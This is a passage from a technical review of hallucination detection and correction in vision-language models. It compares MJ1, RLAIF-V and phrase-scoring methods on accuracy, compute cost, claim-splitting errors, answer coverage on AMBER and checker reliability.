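MJ1 has the highest average, but three of the four tasks, and so three quarters of the pairs, concern images that a model generated or edited. Only the reasoning task resembles judging written answers about a given image, and there MJ1 scores 3.1 points below Gemini 3 Pro. That task also rewards sound reasoning and depth, not just visual accuracy. In MJ1's training data, 50,000 of the 70,000 examples also concern generated or edited images, and the other 20,000 come from RLAIF-V. MJ1's score is therefore weak evidence of how well it detects hallucinated text.

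The five-part structure helped a little without training. When the base model followed it instead of reasoning freely, accuracy on 500 pairs per task rose from 62.4% to 66.2% on image editing and from 53.4% to 55.1% on reasoning. The reasoning gain amounts to eight or nine pairs, which could be chance. Full training raised reasoning accuracy by 19.1 points, but the researchers did not train a judge without the structure, so how much the structure contributed to that gain is unknown.

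A test that replaced the images gives better evidence that the structure makes the untrained model use the picture. The model's accuracy fell close to chance with a blank image or one from another pair. Its consistency was lowest with an image from another pair, probably because accurate observations of the wrong scene contradict the claims in both answers.

### More computation and errors in splitting

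Checking individual claims takes more model calls than rating whole responses. Ranking 16 answers with ten claims each takes 160 questions, plus splitting the answers into claims, instead of 16 pointwise ratings. Yu and colleagues spent 48 hours generating and labelling data for the 7-billion-parameter RLAIF-V model and 6 hours training it, using the same eight graphics processors. Phrase scoring took four times as long per question as M3ID, another method that corrects a model while it writes. Gunjal and colleagues' classifier avoids most of this extra computation because it labels every sentence in one pass.

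The result also depends on how the response is split into claims. If "it has six" is separated from the sentence about the train, the checker can't know what "it" is. A claim such as "six red cars" combines a number and a colour, so a "no" doesn't show which is wrong. RLAIF-V drops opinions, so it could discard a remark about how happy the passengers look without checking whether the image shows any passengers.

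### Short and vague answers

RLAIF-V scores an answer by counting its rejected claims, so the score alone would favour answers that say less. If the count were divided by the total number of claims, adding safe statements would offset an error, and Yu and colleagues found that the plain count ranked pairs more accurately. They rely on the length filter to limit the bias towards short answers.

AMBER shows whether a model's answers cover less after training or correction. The table gives the share of answers with a hallucination and the share of the listed objects that the answers mention, before and after each method. The figures for RLAIF-V come from Zhang, Sun and colleagues.

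| Method and answering model | Answers with a hallucination | Objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence detector, LLaVA-1.5 | 36.4% → 13.4% | 51.0% → 47.3% |
| The same pairs, retrained by Alqahtani and colleagues | 35.9% → 25.1% | 51.7% → 50.0% |
| RLAIF-V, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.4% → 16.0% | 51.0% → 50.2% |
| Phrase scoring, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.4% → 20.1% | 51.0% → 48.2% |
| Phrase scoring, LLaVA-Next-7B | 37.6% → 21.1% | 55.8% → 45.3% |
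| Phrase scoring, LLaVA-1.5-13B | 28.8% → 24.1% | 49.4% → 52.0% |

In five of the six rows, the answers mention fewer of the objects in the picture, and for LLaVA-Next-7B the drop is more than 10 points. The last row shows that this drop is avoidable. In a related result, InstructBLIP's descriptions became slightly more generic when Gunjal and colleagues trained it directly on their span labels.

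### The checker's eyesight

A claim-by-claim method can't be more accurate than its checker's reading of the image. When RLAIF-V used a checker with 12 billion parameters instead of 34 billion, people's agreement with its labels fell by 6.7 points, and the trained model described nonexistent objects much more often. LLaVA-1.5-7B's labels for the phrase scorer agreed with AMBER's tool in 87.4% of cases.

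Small error rates add up over a long answer. Suppose a checker is right about 90% of claims, its mistakes are independent, and it compares two different answers of ten claims each, one with a single false claim and one with none. It will reject more claims in the faulty answer 60% of the time, reject equally many 24% of the time and rank the faulty answer higher 16% of the time. RLAIF-V discards ties, so about one in five of the remaining pairs would have the wrong label. The risk is smaller when the answers share most of their claims, because the checker tends to make the same mistakes on both.

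Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4V often misjudged which objects were present and how many there were, so for their own evaluation they gave GPT-4 a text description of each image instead of the image itself. People had corrected these descriptions and extended them to 706 words on average. People agreed with 96 of 100 verdicts, compared with 85 of 100 for MMHal-Bench, which gives its grader less information about the image. But people have to check every description, so the method suits a fixed test set better than a stream of new images.
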